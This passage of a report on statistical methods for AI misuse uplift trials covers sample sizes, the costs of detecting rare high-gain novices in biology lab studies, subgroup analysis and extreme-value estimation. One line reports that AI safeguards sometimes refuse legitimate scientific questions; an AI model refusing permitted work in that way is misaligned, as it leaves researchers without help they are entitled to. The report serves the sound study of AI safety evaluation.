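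Kallus uses predictions more cautiously. He considers the average effect among the 10% of people affected worst. Nobody can identify these people, but their average must be at least as bad as that of any other 10%, including the 10% whose traits predict the worst effect. He applied this to a hypothetical change in French job-search counselling and found that it would help slightly on average but harm a substantial group.

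The same reasoning works for large gains. If the 10% of volunteers with the most favourable traits gain 20 points on average, then the 10% who really gain most must gain at least 20 points on average. The upper limit depends on how much gains vary among people with the same traits, and it is looser for smaller groups. Suppose traits predict the same gain for everyone, and individual gains vary around it with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average gain could then be up to 15 points above the prediction for the top 10%, and up to 50 points above it for the top 1%.

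### Testing the same person with and without AI

The obvious way to measure one person's gain is to observe that person both with and without AI. In a crossover trial, each volunteer works with AI on one task and without it on another, and researchers randomise the order. Zhang's group of ten novices worked roughly this way.

The difference between a volunteer's two scores still includes luck and any difference in the difficulty of the tasks, so it is not her individual gain. The statistician Stephen Senn has long warned medical researchers against treating such differences as individual effects. A patient who does better on a drug than on a placebo may just have had a better week, and calling him a responder assumes he would respond again. Suppose AI raises everyone's score by exactly 5 points, and each person's scores vary by a standard deviation of 10 points from one task to the next.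 In a crossover trial with one task under each condition, the top 5% of volunteers would appear to gain at least 28 points. Yes-or-no outcomes have the same problem. If everyone had a 50% chance of success with or without AI, about a quarter of the volunteers would succeed only with AI.

The solution is to test each person on more tasks. With four tasks under each condition, the apparent gain of the top 5% in this example would fall to about 17 points, and further tasks would bring it closer to the true 5. Researchers could also check whether the people who gained most on the first pair of tasks also gained most on the second. If they did, some of the differences between people would be lasting.

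But people learn from repetition, which makes it harder to keep the conditions separate. A volunteer who learns from a model how to keep cells alive still knows it when she works without AI, so her later score is too high and her gain looks too small. If she works without AI first, the practice raises her later score with AI, and her gain looks too large. Randomising the order can balance the effects of practice across the group, but not within one person, who follows only one order. Amazon's volunteers who revised their plans with the model had this problem too, since they also had extra time.

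Crossover trials are most practical for short questions on separate topics, where answering one helps little with the next. In laboratory work, people learn the skill by succeeding at the task. If Hong and colleagues had put each volunteer through their eight-week programme twice with AI and twice without it, the trial would have lasted 32 weeks, and by the end no volunteer would still have been a novice.

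## How many participants would it take to detect a rare high-gain group?

Researchers can't easily test each laboratory volunteer with and without AI, but they can recruit more volunteers. Getting one high-gain person into the AI arm takes far fewer volunteers than showing statistically that such people exist.

### The chance of recruiting one

Suppose one novice in 200 is a high-gain individual. A randomly chosen volunteer then has a 99.5% chance of being ordinary, and all 77 people in an arm of 77 are ordinary with probability $0.995^{77}$, or 68%. The arm therefore includes at least one high-gain individual only 32% of the time. If $s$ is the share of such people in the population and $n$ is the size of the arm,

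$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1 - s)^n$$

The trial by Hong and colleagues had 77 people in its AI arm, so it had a 7% chance of including anyone of a type that occurs once in 1,000 people. It would usually have missed a one-in-200 type too. An arm needs about 600 people to have a 95% chance of including someone of the one-in-200 type, and about 3,000 for the one-in-1,000 type. The whole trial would have to be twice as large, because high-gain people in the internet-only arm never use the model.

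Such a person may not succeed even if the trial includes her. If one person in 1,000 were in the high-gain group and the model gave each of them a 50% chance of finishing, the AI arm would need about 6,000 people for a 95% chance of at least one success from that group.

Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that formal power calculations suit this kind of study. As a rule of thumb, they suggest making the AI arm about as large as the inverse of the probability that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. For a very determined attacker, who gives up 1% of the time, the arm would have 100 people. Such an attacker would make about 100 attempts on average if he kept failing, so 100 volunteers who each try once are a rough substitute for him. They also want the trial to catch successful uplift that occurs about 1% of the time, but an arm of 100 would miss it 37% of the time. A 95% chance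 of seeing it would require about 300 people.

### No successes among 77 people

If nobody in an arm succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. Suppose none of the 77 people with AI had finished. If the true rate were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^{77}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches 3.8%. Statisticians have a shortcut for this limit, the rule of three:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

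The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 77 people the rule gives 3.9%, or about one novice in 26. Among 1,000 would-be attackers with the same abilities, that rate would produce 39 successes.

To bring the limit down to one in 1,000, researchers would need to give AI to 3,000 volunteers and see no successes. For one in a million, they would need three million volunteers. A single success in an arm of 77 would raise the limit to about 6%.

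### Detecting a difference between averages

The rule of three applies only if nobody succeeds. When some people succeed without AI, researchers have to show that the AI arm's success rate is higher by more than chance would explain. The usual formula for the number of people in each arm is

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\big[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)\,\big]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the true success rates with and without AI. The value of $z_\alpha$ sets how strong the evidence must be and is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The value of $z_\beta$ sets the power and is 0.842 for 80% power.

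Suppose that everyone has a 5% chance of success without AI, and that the model raises this to 50% for one person in 20 and doesn't help anyone else. The AI arm's average success rate is then

$$p_1 = 0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.50 = 0.0725$$

A tenfold gain for 5% of people has moved the average by only 2.25 percentage points. The squared sum of the two $z$ values is 6.18, the bracket is 0.0672 + 0.0475 = 0.1147, and the squared difference is 0.000506, so

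$$n = \frac{6.18 \times 0.1147}{0.000506} \approx 1{,}400$$

The trial would need 2,800 people. On average, about 101 of the 1,400 people with AI would succeed, compared with 70 of the 1,400 without it. Chance alone typically changes that gap by about 13 successes, so a smaller trial would often fail to distinguish the gap from chance.

The number of participants needed grows quickly as the high-gain group becomes rarer. Halving the group's share halves the difference between the averages, and because the formula divides by the square of that difference, the trial then needs roughly four times as many participants.

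| Share whose chance rises from 5% to 50% | AI arm's average | Size of AI arm for a 95% chance of including one | Size of each arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 14 | 130 |
| 10% | 9.5% | 29 | 410 |
| 5% | 7.25% | 59 | 1,400 |
| 2% | 5.9% | 149 | 7,900 |
| 1% | 5.45% | 299 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 5.045% | 2,995 | 2.9 million |

An arm of 3,000 would probably include someone of the rarest type, but the trial would have almost no chance of showing it, because about 150 ordinary people in the same arm would also succeed. If 16% of volunteers dropped out and counted as failures, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, the 1,400 participants needed would rise to about 1,700. Testing whether one subgroup gains more than another takes even larger samples.

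Scored outcomes have the same problem. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the model raises the scores of 2% of people by 30 points, the average rises by 0.6 points. Researchers would need about 8,000 people in each arm to detect that increase.

Detection is much easier when nobody can complete the task without AI. Suppose AI takes one person in 1,000 from certain failure to certain success, raising the average success rate from 0 to 0.1%. The formula gives about 6,200 people in each arm. The same rise of 0.1 percentage points from a starting rate of 5% would require about 590,000 in each arm.

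The formula is unreliable here, though. It assumes that chance variation in the success rates follows a bell curve, which is reasonable when the expected number of successes in each arm is at least five to ten. With 6,200 people in each arm, the expected number is six in the AI arm and zero in the internet-only arm. Researchers can instead use Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability that chance would put so many of the successes in the AI arm. If all the successes are in the AI arm, that probability is one in 16 for four successes, which is not significant at the 5% level, and one in 32 for five, which is significant. To have an 80% chance of at least five successes, the AI arm needs about 6,700 people. If one person in the internet-only arm succeeded, the AI arm would need seven successes for a significant result.

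### The power and cost of the largest laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues ran into this problem with the formula. They had registered a test based on the bell curve and planned for 90% power with about 75 people in each arm, but so few people finished that they switched to Fisher's test before analysing the results.

They also calculated the trial's power, given that 6.6% of the internet-only arm finished. It had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (12.3% of the AI arm finishing) and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3 (17.4% finishing). The calculation took only the 6.6% from the trial's data, so it avoids the circularity common in power calculations done after a trial, where researchers plug in the effect they have just observed. The figures are probably optimistic, because an exact calculation for Fisher's test, which is stricter, gives roughly 25% and 60%.

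The internet-only arm had five successes, so the AI arm, which had four, would have needed 13 for a significant result. If AI had taken one novice in 50 from certain failure to certain success, it would have added only one or two successes on average. Detecting that rise, from 6.6% to 8.6%, would take about 2,200 people in each arm.

The planners might have chosen a larger trial if they had expected fewer people to finish. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the superforecasters' medians were 8% without AI and 16% with it. A trial planned around those figures would have needed about 280 people in each arm for the same 90% power, nearly four times as many as took part.

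The trial cost $1.9 million, according to Righetti's post for METR, or about $12,400 per participant. He compares it with two sets of biology test questions for AI models, which cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Developers can reuse such tests on new models, but he notes that models usually "beat" them within months.

Righetti writes that most of a trial's costs are fixed, but he is referring to how easy it is to let the same participants use another AI model. Adding participants would require more spending on wages, materials and laboratory space. The table therefore gives two rough estimates, one assuming that half of the $1.9 million would stay the same whatever the number of participants, and one assuming that none of it would.

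| Effect of AI | People in both arms | Cost if half is fixed | Cost if nothing is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person in 20 goes from 5% to 50% | 2,800 | $18 million | $35 million |
| One in 50 goes from certain failure to certain success, and the internet-only rate is 6.6% | 4,300 | $28 million | $54 million |
| One in 1,000 goes from certain failure to certain success, and nobody succeeds without AI | 13,400 | $84 million | $166 million |

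If 2,800 volunteers each worked the maximum of 156 hours at $20 an hour, wages alone would cost about $8.7 million. Recruiting people likely to gain a lot could make the trials much smaller.

Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than money. Righetti says the scarce resource is talent, especially people who can run the operations, and the 2025 trial took four people's dedicated attention for more than a year. The laboratory handled 153 participants in two daily shifts. At that rate, a trial of 2,800 would take 18 rounds of eight weeks, or almost three years. Four new frontier models appeared during the 2025 trial alone, so the results of the larger trial would describe models that few people still used.

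Finding volunteers is also hard. Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon invited more than 7,000 people to its trial of attack planning to get 527 usable participants, who spent at most two days on it. At the same rate, a trial of 2,800 people would require about 37,000 invitations, and a smaller share of people would probably agree to eight weeks in a laboratory.

### Misses and false alarms

Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real effect, which treats a false alarm as the more serious mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues think a miss is more serious when studying AI misuse, so they propose that trials have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. This cuts the risk of missing such an effect to 5% or less.

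*Principles and Guidelines* goes the other way. It recommends a P value below 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. A stricter test makes a miss more likely unless the trial grows. For the example in which one person in 20 goes from 5% to 50%, the two standards require these numbers of people in each arm, using one-sided tests:

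| | 80% power | 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% risk of a false alarm | 1,400 | 2,450 |
| 0.5% risk of a false alarm | 2,650 | 4,040 |

Raising power from 80% to 95% takes 75% more people, and satisfying both standards takes almost three times as many. The required number depends far more on the choice of the smallest effect that matters. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold improvement as an example. If 5% of people succeed without AI, this would mean 25% succeed with it, and about 64 people in each arm would give 95% power. The 2025 laboratory trial was large enough to meet this standard.

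A trial with enough participants to detect its target average effect could still miss a rare high-gain group completely. If only one person in 20 could benefit and 5% of participants succeeded without AI, the AI arm's success rate could be at most 10%, or twice the baseline, even if the model made everyone in that group certain to succeed. To look for such a group, researchers would have to define the smallest effect they want to detect by how many people gain and how much, then calculate how much that would change the average.

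Amazon's criterion for material uplift required the average score to rise by at least 10% of the scale. If fewer than 10% of people gain anything and nobody else changes, the average can't rise that much, even if everyone who gains goes from the lowest score to the highest, so a larger sample wouldn't help. The criterion also required significant results for both new and revised plans. If each test had 80% power and the two were independent, the chance of passing both would be 64%. Gupta and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues would report both corrected and uncorrected P values.

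Accepting more false alarms would reduce misses without recruiting more participants. With the 2025 trial's numbers, raising the allowed risk of a false alarm from 5% to 20% would raise the power to detect an odds ratio of 2 from 36% to about 67%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often models are dangerous and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one model in ten had this effect and the effect was dangerous, the 20% threshold would lead to less harm on average as long as a miss was more than about 4.4 times as bad as a false alarm. If one model in 100 did, a miss would have to be more than about 48 times as bad.

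A factor of 48 seems easy to justify for a model that could help cause a pandemic, but false alarms can delay useful models, and Righetti notes that safeguards sometimes refuse legitimate scientific questions. He proposes a trial about every six months. If every model were harmless, a 20% risk of a false alarm in each trial would produce one every two and a half years on average, compared with one every ten years at 5%. Repeating a trial could correct some false alarms, but companies might start to ignore alarms that were often wrong.

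How much a missed effect matters also depends on whether the developer can undo the release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, so a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. Righetti says this reasoning fails for irreversible releases. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, the developer can't take them back. This is a good reason to demand more statistical power before releasing a model's weights than before offering the same model online.

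### What a null result excludes

The 2025 trial found no significant effect, but its 95% interval for the difference in success rates extended up to 6.9 percentage points. If AI never caused anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded, probably no more than about one novice in 14 needed AI to succeed. The data are consistent with shares as different as one in 20 and one in 1,000.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers use an equivalence test to support a claim of safety, rather than report "no significant difference". The researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then test whether the data exclude an effect of that size. An imprecise trial fails this test, whereas in an ordinary significance test imprecision makes a reassuring result more likely.

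Ruling out small effects takes very large trials. Suppose that 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the 2025 trial, and that AI makes no difference. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 5 percentage points, researchers would need about 300 people in each arm. Ruling out a rise of 1 point would take about 7,600 in each arm, and a rise of 0.1 points would take about 760,000. If the task were so hard that nobody succeeded, 3,000 people with AI would be enough to rule out a success rate above 0.1%.

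*STREAM (ChemBio)* advises researchers to state clearly what their study does and doesn't have the power to show. For the 2025 laboratory trial, that would mean stating that it had about 80% power to detect a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 20%, or roughly one novice in seven gaining the ability to finish. The null result therefore gives little information about gains limited to a smaller share of novices.

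Righetti still considers the result very informative, partly because it provided a baseline for what novices can do, which had been a major point of disagreement. He says that if a future trial found uplift of, for example, 15 percentage points, the baseline would help people understand what that meant for biosecurity. Detecting a rise that large from 6.6% would take only about 64 people in each arm, so policymakers could learn from a trial of similar size whether a newer model had started to help many novices.

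## Can subgroup analysis identify who gains most?

Researchers could find a rare high-gain group with far fewer volunteers if they knew in advance who its members were likely to be. A moderator is a trait, such as education or experience with AI, that is measured before the trial and may change how much a person gains. If a moderator identifies the high-gain people, comparing the gains of people with and without the trait can reveal an effect that is hard to see in the overall average.

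### Testing for a difference between subgroups

Testing the AI model's effect separately in each subgroup can suggest that it helps only some people when it helps everyone equally. Suppose a trial has 80% power to detect its average effect, and the volunteers form two equal-sized subgroups that AI helps by the same amount. Each subgroup has only half the people, so the power within it is about 51%. About half the time, the effect will be significant in one subgroup and not in the other. Researchers who conclude that AI helps only where the result is significant would then report that it helps one kind of person and not the other.

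The right way to compare subgroups is an interaction test, which estimates the gain in each subgroup and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001) compared this method with testing each subgroup separately, using simulated trials in which the subgroups did not differ. Separate tests wrongly found a difference in 7% to 66% of cases, depending on whether the treatment worked overall. Interaction tests did so in 5% of cases, which is the expected rate. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, cites a survey of 50 medical trial reports in which 35 included subgroup analyses, and only 42% of those used an interaction test.

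### Why interactions need large samples

Interaction tests have a drawback, which the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose $N$ volunteers are split equally between the two arms, and half of each arm has the trait. Scores within every group have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The average effect is the difference between two means of $N/2$ people each, so its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

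$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The interaction is the difference between two differences, so it involves four means of $N/4$ people each:

$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The chance error is twice as large. Because it shrinks only with the square root of the sample, researchers need four times as many people to detect an interaction as large as the average effect. If the interaction is half as large, they need 16 times as many. In general,

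$$\text{sample needed, relative to the average effect} = 4 \left(\frac{\text{average effect}}{\text{interaction}}\right)^2$$

| Gain in one half | Gain in the other half | Average effect | Interaction | Relative sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 1 |
| −10 | 50 | 20 | 60 | 0.44 |

The simulations match this formula. Brookes and colleagues found that the sample had to be four times as large to detect an interaction the size of the overall effect, and at least a hundred times as large to detect one less than 20% of that size. In *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (2004), the same team reported that a trial with 80% power to detect its overall effect had only 29% power to detect an interaction of the same size.

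For an interaction half as large, the power is 10%. A significant result from such a weak test is also misleading, because only an unusually large estimate can reach significance. Gelman calculates that the significant estimates would average more than three times the true interaction.

The factor of 16 depends on his assumption that gains differ only moderately, which is reasonable for most medical treatments. But people who worry about AI misuse fear something more like the table's third row, in which one group gains everything. In that case a subgroup analysis can be much more sensitive than a comparison of averages, provided that the trait is a good one. Take the earlier example of a model that raises one person in 20 from a 5% to a 50% chance of success and doesn't help anyone else. Detecting the rise in the average took about 1,400 people in each arm. With the same test and the same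 80% power, the interaction requires these numbers:

| Trait measured before the trial | Extra gain of people with the trait | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| Picks out exactly the high-gain 5% | 45 points | 185 |
| Picks out 20% of volunteers, including all the high-gain people | 11.25 points | 510 |
| Picks out half of volunteers, including all the high-gain people | 4.5 points | 1,400 |
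| Picks out half of volunteers, including four in five high-gain people | 2.7 points | 3,900 |

The first row is only a rough guide, because each arm would contain about nine high-gain people. A trait that precisely identifies high-gain people cuts the sample to about an eighth, whereas a vague one makes the trial larger than if the researchers had ignored subgroups. Nobody yet knows of a precise trait for AI misuse. Skill with language models is an obvious candidate, since the best-scoring team in RAND's planning trial had a lot of it, but this evidence comes from only one team.

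### Star signs and other chance findings

If researchers don't know which trait matters, they may try many. Testing 20 irrelevant traits at the usual 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one significant result. The blog Data Colada lists this kind of searching first among the likely reasons so many interaction studies appear to work. Its example is a researcher who gets a P value of 0.14, then splits the sample by the age of the participants' fathers and gets 0.048.

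The best-known warning about subgroup analysis comes from ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments in 17,187 patients at 417 hospitals. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (1988) reports that aspirin cut deaths in the first month or so from 11.8% to 9.4%, a difference that chance could hardly explain in so large a trial. The journal wanted subgroup analyses, so the researchers included one by star sign to show how far to trust them. Among patients born under Gemini or Libra, 150 died with aspirin and 147 with a placebo, so aspirin seemed useless for them. Among everyone else, 654 died with aspirin and 869 with a placebo.

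An interaction test would not have exposed the mistake. If a sixth of the patients were born under those two signs, the test gives a P value of about 0.01. That P value is misleading because someone picked the two worst signs out of 12 after seeing the results. If star sign made no difference, the two worst signs would still look this different from the other ten about one time in five.

Medical researchers have therefore written rules for judging subgroup claims. ICEMAN, a checklist by Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), covers five points for trials:

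- whether the researchers predicted the direction of the difference in advance
- whether earlier evidence supports it
- whether an interaction test makes chance an unlikely explanation
- whether they tested only a few moderators
- whether they avoided arbitrary cut-offs when dividing people into groups

The star-sign result does fairly well on the third condition but fails the other three. A misuse trial could meet most of these conditions if its researchers registered two or three moderators before it began and predicted the direction of each one's effect. The second condition is harder to meet because hardly any earlier trials of AI misuse tested moderators.

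The PATH Statement (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) recommends a different way of limiting the number of tests. Researchers combine several traits into one prediction of how each person would do without the treatment, then compare the treatment's absolute effect at different levels of that prediction. In a misuse trial, they would predict each volunteer's chance of success using only the internet, then compare the risk difference between people with high and low chances. This requires one test instead of many and accounts for people differing in several ways at once. But it finds only gains that rise or fall with the predicted chance, so it might miss people who are especially skilled at using AI but have an ordinary chance of success without it.

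### Moderators in the largest laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues tested whether several traits moderated the effect of AI in their eight-week laboratory trial. They analyzed only cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. In the table, a ratio of 1 means that the effect was the same at every level of the trait, and a ratio of 0.5 means that the odds ratio for AI halved with each standard deviation increase in the trait.

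| Trait | Ratio per standard deviation (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Non-verbal reasoning | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) | 0.90 |
| Earlier biology experience | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) | 0.27 |
| Earlier experience with AI, as reported by the volunteer | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) | 0.12 |

None of these results is significant. If anything, people with less experience with biology or AI gained more, which is the opposite of what someone worried about skilled AI users would predict.

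Hong and colleagues identified no subgroups with substantially different effects, but the trial could have missed very large differences. If a trait divided the 153 volunteers into equal halves, the trial would have had 80% power only if the two halves' gains differed by at least about 44 percentage points. Even if AI had raised the success rate by 36 points in one half and lowered it by 8 in the other, the trial would have had a one in five chance of missing the difference.

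The interval for reasoning is just as wide. The odds ratio for AI in cell culture was about 1.8 overall. For someone whose reasoning score was one standard deviation above average, the data are compatible with an odds ratio from 0.7 to 4.1. If that person's chance of success without AI was 55%, AI might have lowered it to 46% or raised it to 83%. The reasoning test is also weak because the researchers gave it at the end of the trial, when some people had already left.

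Cell culture results are also poorly suited to finding rare large gains, because more than half of the internet-only arm completed that task. A trait that mattered only for completing the full sequence of tasks would not appear in those results, and the trial could not have tested for such a trait because only nine participants in total finished the sequence.

### Why usage can't define a subgroup

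Even if the AI arm's heavy users had been much more successful than its light users, that would not show that AI helped them, although they could be seen as the subgroup that really received the treatment. They were not significantly more successful at cell culture. Each standard deviation of extra use per session was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73), and uploading more images had almost no association with success (odds ratio 0.95, 0.59 to 1.52).

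A model that helps nobody can still appear to help the volunteers who use it most. For example, half the volunteers might be persistent and have a 70% chance of success, while the rest have a 40% chance. If the persistent ones also send more prompts, heavy users will succeed 70% of the time and light users 40% of the time, and the difference will look like an effect of the model. A useful model could also look harmful, because a volunteer whose cells keep dying may ask for help every day, while one who succeeds early has no reason to ask.

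Researchers can compare the two arms by experience measured before the trial, because random assignment puts experienced people in both. They can't do this for heavy AI use, because the internet-only arm has no heavy AI users. Some of its members would have used AI heavily in the other arm, but nobody knows which ones.

Even behaviour that researchers can measure in both arms is an unsafe basis for subgroups if it happens during the trial. Hong and colleagues tested the number of YouTube searches as a moderator and found nothing significant (ratio 0.66, 0.27 to 1.65). But people with AI made fewer internet searches overall. A person in the AI arm who rarely searched YouTube may have been asking the model instead, whereas one in the internet-only arm may have been losing interest, so the two are not comparable. *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)*, a plan for reviewing subgroup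 claims in medicine, therefore records whether each subgroup is based on a trait from before the trial or on something that happened after it began.

Usage data are still useful for planning the next trial. If researchers found that a short test of prompting skill predicted heavy and effective use, they could give that test to both arms beforehand.

### Letting an algorithm look for the subgroups

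Researchers who can't name the right moderator can have an algorithm search for combinations of traits. A common one, the causal forest, takes a random sample of the volunteers and finds the trait and cut-off that split them into the two groups whose gains differ most, such as people above and below a certain level of AI experience. It keeps splitting the groups this way until they are small. It repeats the process on hundreds or thousands of random samples, each producing one "tree". To predict a new person's gain, it finds her group in each tree and averages the results.

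An algorithm that looks for large differences will find some in random noise. The usual protection within each tree is to choose the dividing lines with one set of volunteers and estimate the gains with another. Researchers then need a further check on the whole forest, because its predictions may still be wrong. Imai describes one that works with any prediction method:

1. Divide the volunteers at random, and train the algorithm on one part.
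2. Predict the gain of everyone in the other part from their traits alone.
3. Sort these people by predicted gain into, for example, five equal groups.
4. Within each group, subtract the internet-only arm's mean from the AI arm's mean.
5. Test whether the five differences vary by more than chance.

The predictions are used only to sort people into groups. Each group's gain is estimated by comparing the people in it who were randomly assigned to treatment with those assigned to control. If the algorithm has learned nothing, the five groups will have roughly equal gains. The disadvantage is that each step uses only part of the data, so researchers often swap the parts' roles and combine the results, which is called cross-fitting.

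Small trials estimate subgroup gains very imprecisely. In Imai's simulations with causal forests, the chance error in the estimated gain of the top fifth was more than five times as large with 100 people as with 2,500. A misuse trial with 150 volunteers would have about 15 people from each arm in each fifth, so the margin of error on each fifth's gain in cell culture would be about 35 percentage points either way.

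Algorithms can also disagree. Imai applied three of them to an American employment programme with 722 participants. With cross-fitting, the causal forest gave very strong evidence that gains varied (P below 0.001), while another method gave none (P = 0.80). The causal forest also seemed to rank people in the wrong order, since the middle fifth appeared to gain more than the top fifth, though that could be chance. A developer who wanted to know who gains most from an AI model could not rely on such a ranking.

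A prostate cancer trial with 252 patients is closer to the misuse question. The drug shortened survival by only 0.3 months on average. Imai used an algorithm to find exceptional responders, and it picked out about 19% of patients, whose survival the drug seemed to lengthen by 27 months, with a lower confidence limit of 4.5 months. That limit is valid even though the algorithm chose the size of the group after seeing the data. Ordinary intervals, which ignore that choice, contained the true effect only 70% to 87% of the time in his simulations.

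This shows that researchers can find a high-gain group in a moderate-sized trial even when the average gain is about zero. But the other two algorithms put the share of exceptional responders at 32% and 91%, and the 91% group had no clear benefit. Even 19% is far larger than one in 1,000. A trial of 150 people would usually include no one-in-1,000 responder, and an algorithm could not tell from one example which of that person's traits mattered.

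### Unequal gains in trials of ordinary work

Economists have found important moderators in trials of AI at work. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave some of 640 Kenyan small business owners an AI mentor on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. The mentor made no difference to business performance on average. But owners who were already doing well did more than 15% better with it, and those who were doing badly did about 8% worse. An interaction test works best in cases like this, where the difference between the subgroups' effects is far larger than the average effect.

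Other studies found the reverse. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. Productivity rose by about 15% on average, and less experienced and less skilled workers gained most. The most skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) tested 758 management consultants. Those who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43% with AI, and those above average by 17%. These figures compare people with their own earlier scores, so the weaker group's improvement may partly reflect unusually low first scores.

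One possible explanation is that the weakest people gain most when the model's answers are good enough to copy, and the strongest gain most when users must judge which advice to follow. The consultants' trial offers some support. On a task chosen because the model handled it badly, consultants with AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Laboratory work with 2025 models was more like the Kenyan case, because the advice was often wrong and the work lasted weeks. If models become more reliable, the largest gains could shift from competent amateurs to complete beginners, and a moderator that predicted who gained most in one trial might fail to do so in the next.

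These studies differ from misuse trials in two ways. First, they had a good measure of earlier performance, such as a shop's profits or a worker's record, whereas novices have no record of making viruses. The nearest substitute would be a short practical test before the trial. Second, they compared large groups, often halves of the sample, and found gains of tens of per cent in work that people could already do, which is different from a person going from certain failure to success.

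*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a METR trial with only 16 software developers, each of whom did many tasks. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks, so they could look at individual developers. On average, developers took 19% longer with AI. The one developer with more than 50 hours of practice with the main AI tool worked faster with AI, but one person's result can't establish that practice was the reason.

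METR's follow-up had a problem that could matter more for misuse trials. In early 2026 it reported that returning developers now seemed to take 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. But many developers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and some people had declined to take part at all. AI probably helped most with the missing tasks and people, so METR thought the true benefit was larger. The same could happen in a laboratory trial. Someone who has come to depend on a model may leave after being assigned to the internet-only arm, or may refuse to enrol rather than risk eight weeks in it, in which case subgroup analysis can't identify them as someone who gains a lot.

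## Can extreme-value methods estimate the largest gains?

A subgroup analysis can find high-gain people only if some of them took part, and if they are rare, a trial of ordinary size will usually include none. Hydrologists have a similar problem when they estimate the worst flood in a century from 50 years of measurements. They use extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics for estimating how often results more extreme than any on record will occur. If it worked for misuse trials, researchers could use the best scores among 77 volunteers to estimate what the best person in 10,000 would achieve.

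### The shape of a tail

The method starts with a threshold, such as a score of 70. Everyone above it has an excess, the number of points by which they beat it, so a person who scores 82 has an excess of 12. In the 1970s mathematicians proved that for most familiar distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the scores look like. Among the people above the threshold,

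$$P(\text{excess} > y) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale, $\sigma$, is always positive and sets how spread out the excesses are. The shape, $\xi$, sets how quickly large excesses become rare. If the shape is negative, there is a limit that nobody can pass, at $\sigma/|\xi|$ points above the threshold. If it is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, and every further $\sigma$ points cut the share of people remaining by the same factor, about 2.7. If it is positive, that decline slows down and the tail is "heavy", so enormous excesses are rare but never negligible. With a scale of 10 points, the shape makes this much difference:

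| Shape | Largest possible excess | Share of excesses above 20 points | Share above 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 50 points | 7.8% | 0.03% |
| 0 | No limit | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | No limit | 18.6% | 5.3% |

At 20 points the three tails are hard to tell apart, but at 40 points the heavy tail has about 165 times as many people as the tail with a limit. An estimate of the largest scores therefore depends mostly on the tail's shape.

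Researchers first have to choose the threshold. If it is too low, the excesses include ordinary scores that don't follow the distribution, and if it is too high, there are too few excesses. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) describes two plots for choosing it. One shows the average excess over each threshold, which should form a straight line once the threshold is high enough. The other shows the estimated shape at each threshold, which should become roughly constant. Reading both plots requires subjective judgement, and *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) notes that the estimates become less certain as the threshold rises.

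A computer then finds the scale and shape that make the observed excesses most probable. To check the fit, researchers compare the fitted curve with the excesses and see whether another reasonable threshold gives a similar answer. Finally, they extrapolate. If a share $\zeta$ of people score above the threshold $u$, the score that only a smaller share $p$ will beat is

$$x_p = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\zeta}{p}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right]$$

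or $u + \sigma \ln(\zeta/p)$ when the shape is zero. Suppose that a tenth of people score above 70 on a test with no maximum score, the scale is 10 and the shape is zero. One person in 1,000 would then score above 116.

### Eight people at the top of an arm

The standard error of the estimated shape follows from a variance formula in *Estimation of the shape parameter of a generalized Pareto distribution* (2012). With $k$ excesses it is roughly

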